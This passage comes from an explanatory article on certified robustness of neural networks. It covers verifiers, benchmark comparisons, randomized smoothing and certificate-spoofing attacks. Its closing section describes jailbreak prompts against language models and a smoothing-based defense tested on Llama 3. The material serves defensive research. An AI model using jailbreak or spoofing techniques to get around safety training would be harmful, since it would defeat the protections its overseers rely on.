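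Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, brings back distillation, the technique behind the defense that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. It first trains a teacher network against PGD. A student network then learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while an interval loss keeps the student easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the teacher misclassified 11.33% of unaltered images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The student misclassified 20.79% of unaltered images and had a certified error of 34.92%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also uses a robust teacher, but its student copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, that method had better clean accuracy but worse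 certified accuracy than AD-CERT.

### Linear bounds inside verifiers

These hybrid methods depend on verifiers far stronger than those of 2018. The leading verifier in recent competitions, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses a procedure called *branch and bound*, which combines fast linear bounds with the exact search of the older tools. If a linear bound fails, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU into its two modes, as Reluplex did, and bounds each case separately.

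On the small network above, the triangle relaxation gives a lowest margin of $-0.5$, so the first attempt fails. Splitting the first ReLU gives 0.5 when it is off, which certifies that case, but still $-0.5$ when it is on. Splitting the second ReLU within the remaining case gives 0.5 whether it is on or off. These three cases cover the whole box, so the input is certified. On a network with thousands of undecided ReLUs, the verifier often runs out of time.

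Both parts of the name refer to ideas from the methods of 2017 and 2018. The alpha is the free slope under each undecided ReLU, which Wong and Kolter usually fixed and the new verifier optimises. The betas are Lagrange multipliers, which DeepMind's dual also used, and they make the bound account for each split. Kolter helped develop that part. According to De Palma, the leading verifiers have converged on this combination of linear bounds and Lagrangian relaxation. The roughness that makes tight bounds hard to train on doesn't affect a verifier, because it needs no gradient with respect to the network's weights.

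The semidefinite bounds are often tighter but have not been adopted as widely. Jovanović and colleagues left them out of their comparison because these bounds work only on smaller networks. None of the training methods in CTBench uses them.

### Old and new methods tuned alike

Papers on certified training usually copy rivals' results from earlier papers because repeating the experiments takes too much computing time. The newest method therefore has the advantage of the latest verifier and the most careful tuning. CTBench removed this advantage by running the methods on one network design with the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. It also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation.

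Nearly every method improved on its published results in CTBench, and at large radii the older methods nearly matched the newer ones. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified errors were 6.90% for intervals and 6.38% for the best newer method. In CTBench they were 6.20% and 6.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 percentage points. At small radii the newer methods kept their advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified error was 44.01% for intervals and 35.59% for MTL-IBP.

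CTBench also suggests why the radius matters. At small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, so constraining the weights less helped. At large radii, there was no such simple pattern. The methods also failed on many of the same images. At radius 0.3, all six failed to certify 452 of 10,000 MNIST digits, whereas there would have been almost no shared failures if the methods had failed independently. Some digits may lie too close to another class for any of these methods to certify.

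Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Better settings lowered CROWN-IBP's certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from CTBench's 42.89% to 39.06%, and its clean error from 32.40% to 23.67%. At 8/255, training with plain intervals reached a certified error of 64.65%, against 64.73% for MTL-IBP, though MTL-IBP had a lower clean error. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

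They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test set, which inflates the results. When they chose settings using separate images, the results were nearly always worse.

### Certified errors, 2018 and 2026

The table compares some of the lowest certified errors for ReLU networks in 2026 with those of the best single networks of 2018. Recent papers usually report accuracies, which are 100% minus these errors. The last column gives the lowest attack error that Mao, Melis, De Palma and their colleagues report for adversarially trained networks of the same seven-layer design under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

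| Data set | Radius | Clean error, 2018 | Certified error, 2018 | Clean error, 2026 | Certified error, 2026 | Attack error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.23% | 0.75% | 1.47% | 1.03% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.05% | 1.48% | 6.00% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 20.79% | 34.92% | 26.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 67.96% | 46.31% | 64.16% | 57.52% |
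| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | none | none | 60.25% | 69.33% | 65.83% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 84.04% | 93.87% | 71.38% | 85.88% | 74.66% |

AD-CERT produced the 2026 figures for MNIST at radius 0.1 and for both CIFAR-10 rows. The TinyImageNet figures come from MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues, and the ImageNet figures come from De Palma. The 6.00% on MNIST at radius 0.3 comes from plain interval training with better settings. AD-CERT's 6.02% is effectively the same, since repeated training runs can vary by about half a percentage point.

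The improvement on CIFAR-10 is 11 percentage points at 2/255 but less than four at 8/255. The last column also understates what adversarial training can do, because every network in it is small. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported an attack error of about 26% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using much larger networks and generated training images. Some of the gap between 26% and 64% may be errors that no attack has found yet, but most of it probably reflects the accuracy lost in making a network's robustness provable.

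One design without ordinary ReLUs, SortNet (2022), does better at 8/255, with a certified error of 59.61% and a clean error of 45.16%. It belongs to the line of work on Lipschitz constants that Parseval networks began. By design, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a margin can fall by at most $2\epsilon$, and one run of the network is enough for a certificate. On TinyImageNet, however, its certified error is 81.82%, far worse than that of the leading ReLU networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such designs, describes training them as allocating a fixed "margin budget", because a network with limited slopes cannot have large margins everywhere.

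### Randomized smoothing

None of these methods has produced useful box certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter reached ImageNet in 2019 with *randomized smoothing*, which needs no bounds on the network's interior. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and answers with the most common class. Statistics then give a lower limit $p$ on that class's true probability. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states the formula, if $p$ is above one half, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

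$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case the top class fills exactly the half of space that the cloud is leaving. Its probability then falls to one half after $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. PixelDP had used the same idea with a weaker bound. Cohen and his colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. The certificate holds only with high probability, takes up to 100,000 runs of the network per image, and suits Euclidean distance much better than boxes. A full-size ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains only the box in which each value moves by a third of 1/255.

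### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, which ICML chose for an oral presentation, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a "paradox of detection without distinction". They also write that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes and that users may trust a "guaranteed" system too much.

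A certificate rules out a successful attack only within its radius. An attacker who goes beyond that radius can look for an input where the network's answer is wrong but stable enough to be certified. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* calls this certificate spoofing. Earlier work had done it with large changes to the image, and the new attack is designed to use changes too small to notice.

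The theorem allows spoofing but limits it. Suppose the original image has a correct certificate of radius $r_1$, and the altered image has a certificate of radius $r_2$ for the wrong class. The two certified regions cannot overlap, because the network would then assign two classes to the same point. The attacker must therefore move the image by at least $r_1 + r_2$ (apart from the small chance of error in a probabilistic certificate). This protects images with large correct certificates well, but leaves those with small certificates or none as easy targets. At the radii in the table, such easy targets are very common among colour photographs.

 

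Another practical objection is that certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. With ordinary training, the seven-layer network misclassifies 8.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, according to Mao and colleagues. The best certified ReLU network at 8/255 misclassifies 46.31%.

There are two answers to the critics. First, certified training can help even against attacks. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the TAPS network in CTBench had an attack error of 5.34%, compared with 6.17% for a network trained with PGD. In the same tests, certified training also made networks more reliable on many kinds of corrupted digits, but less reliable on others, such as digits with altered brightness. Second, a certificate was never a guarantee of security in general. Kaulen and colleagues do call the products of certified training "provably safe neural networks", the sort of phrase that worries Cullen and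 colleagues, but they also caution that good results on their own data sets may not carry over to other data or threats.

### Language models

Most attempts to certify language models follow randomized smoothing, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The method keeps the fixed part of a prompt, deletes random pieces of the rest, and combines the model's answers to many such copies. The guarantee covers changes to a limited number of pieces, and it depends on how many copies contain none of them. For example, if each copy keeps 20 words out of 200 and the attacker has changed five, about 59% of the copies contain no changed words. Cheng and colleagues also trained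 the model to handle prompts with missing pieces. On Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but these rates were measured against particular attacks and are not certified.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses guarantees for whole conversations. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval bounds and CROWN-IBP to text models that read a document one step at a time, such as Mamba, when an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

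A limit on the number of changed words fits synonym attacks well but jailbreaks less well, because someone writing a jailbreak can usually compose the entire prompt, and there may be no original version for a certificate to protect.
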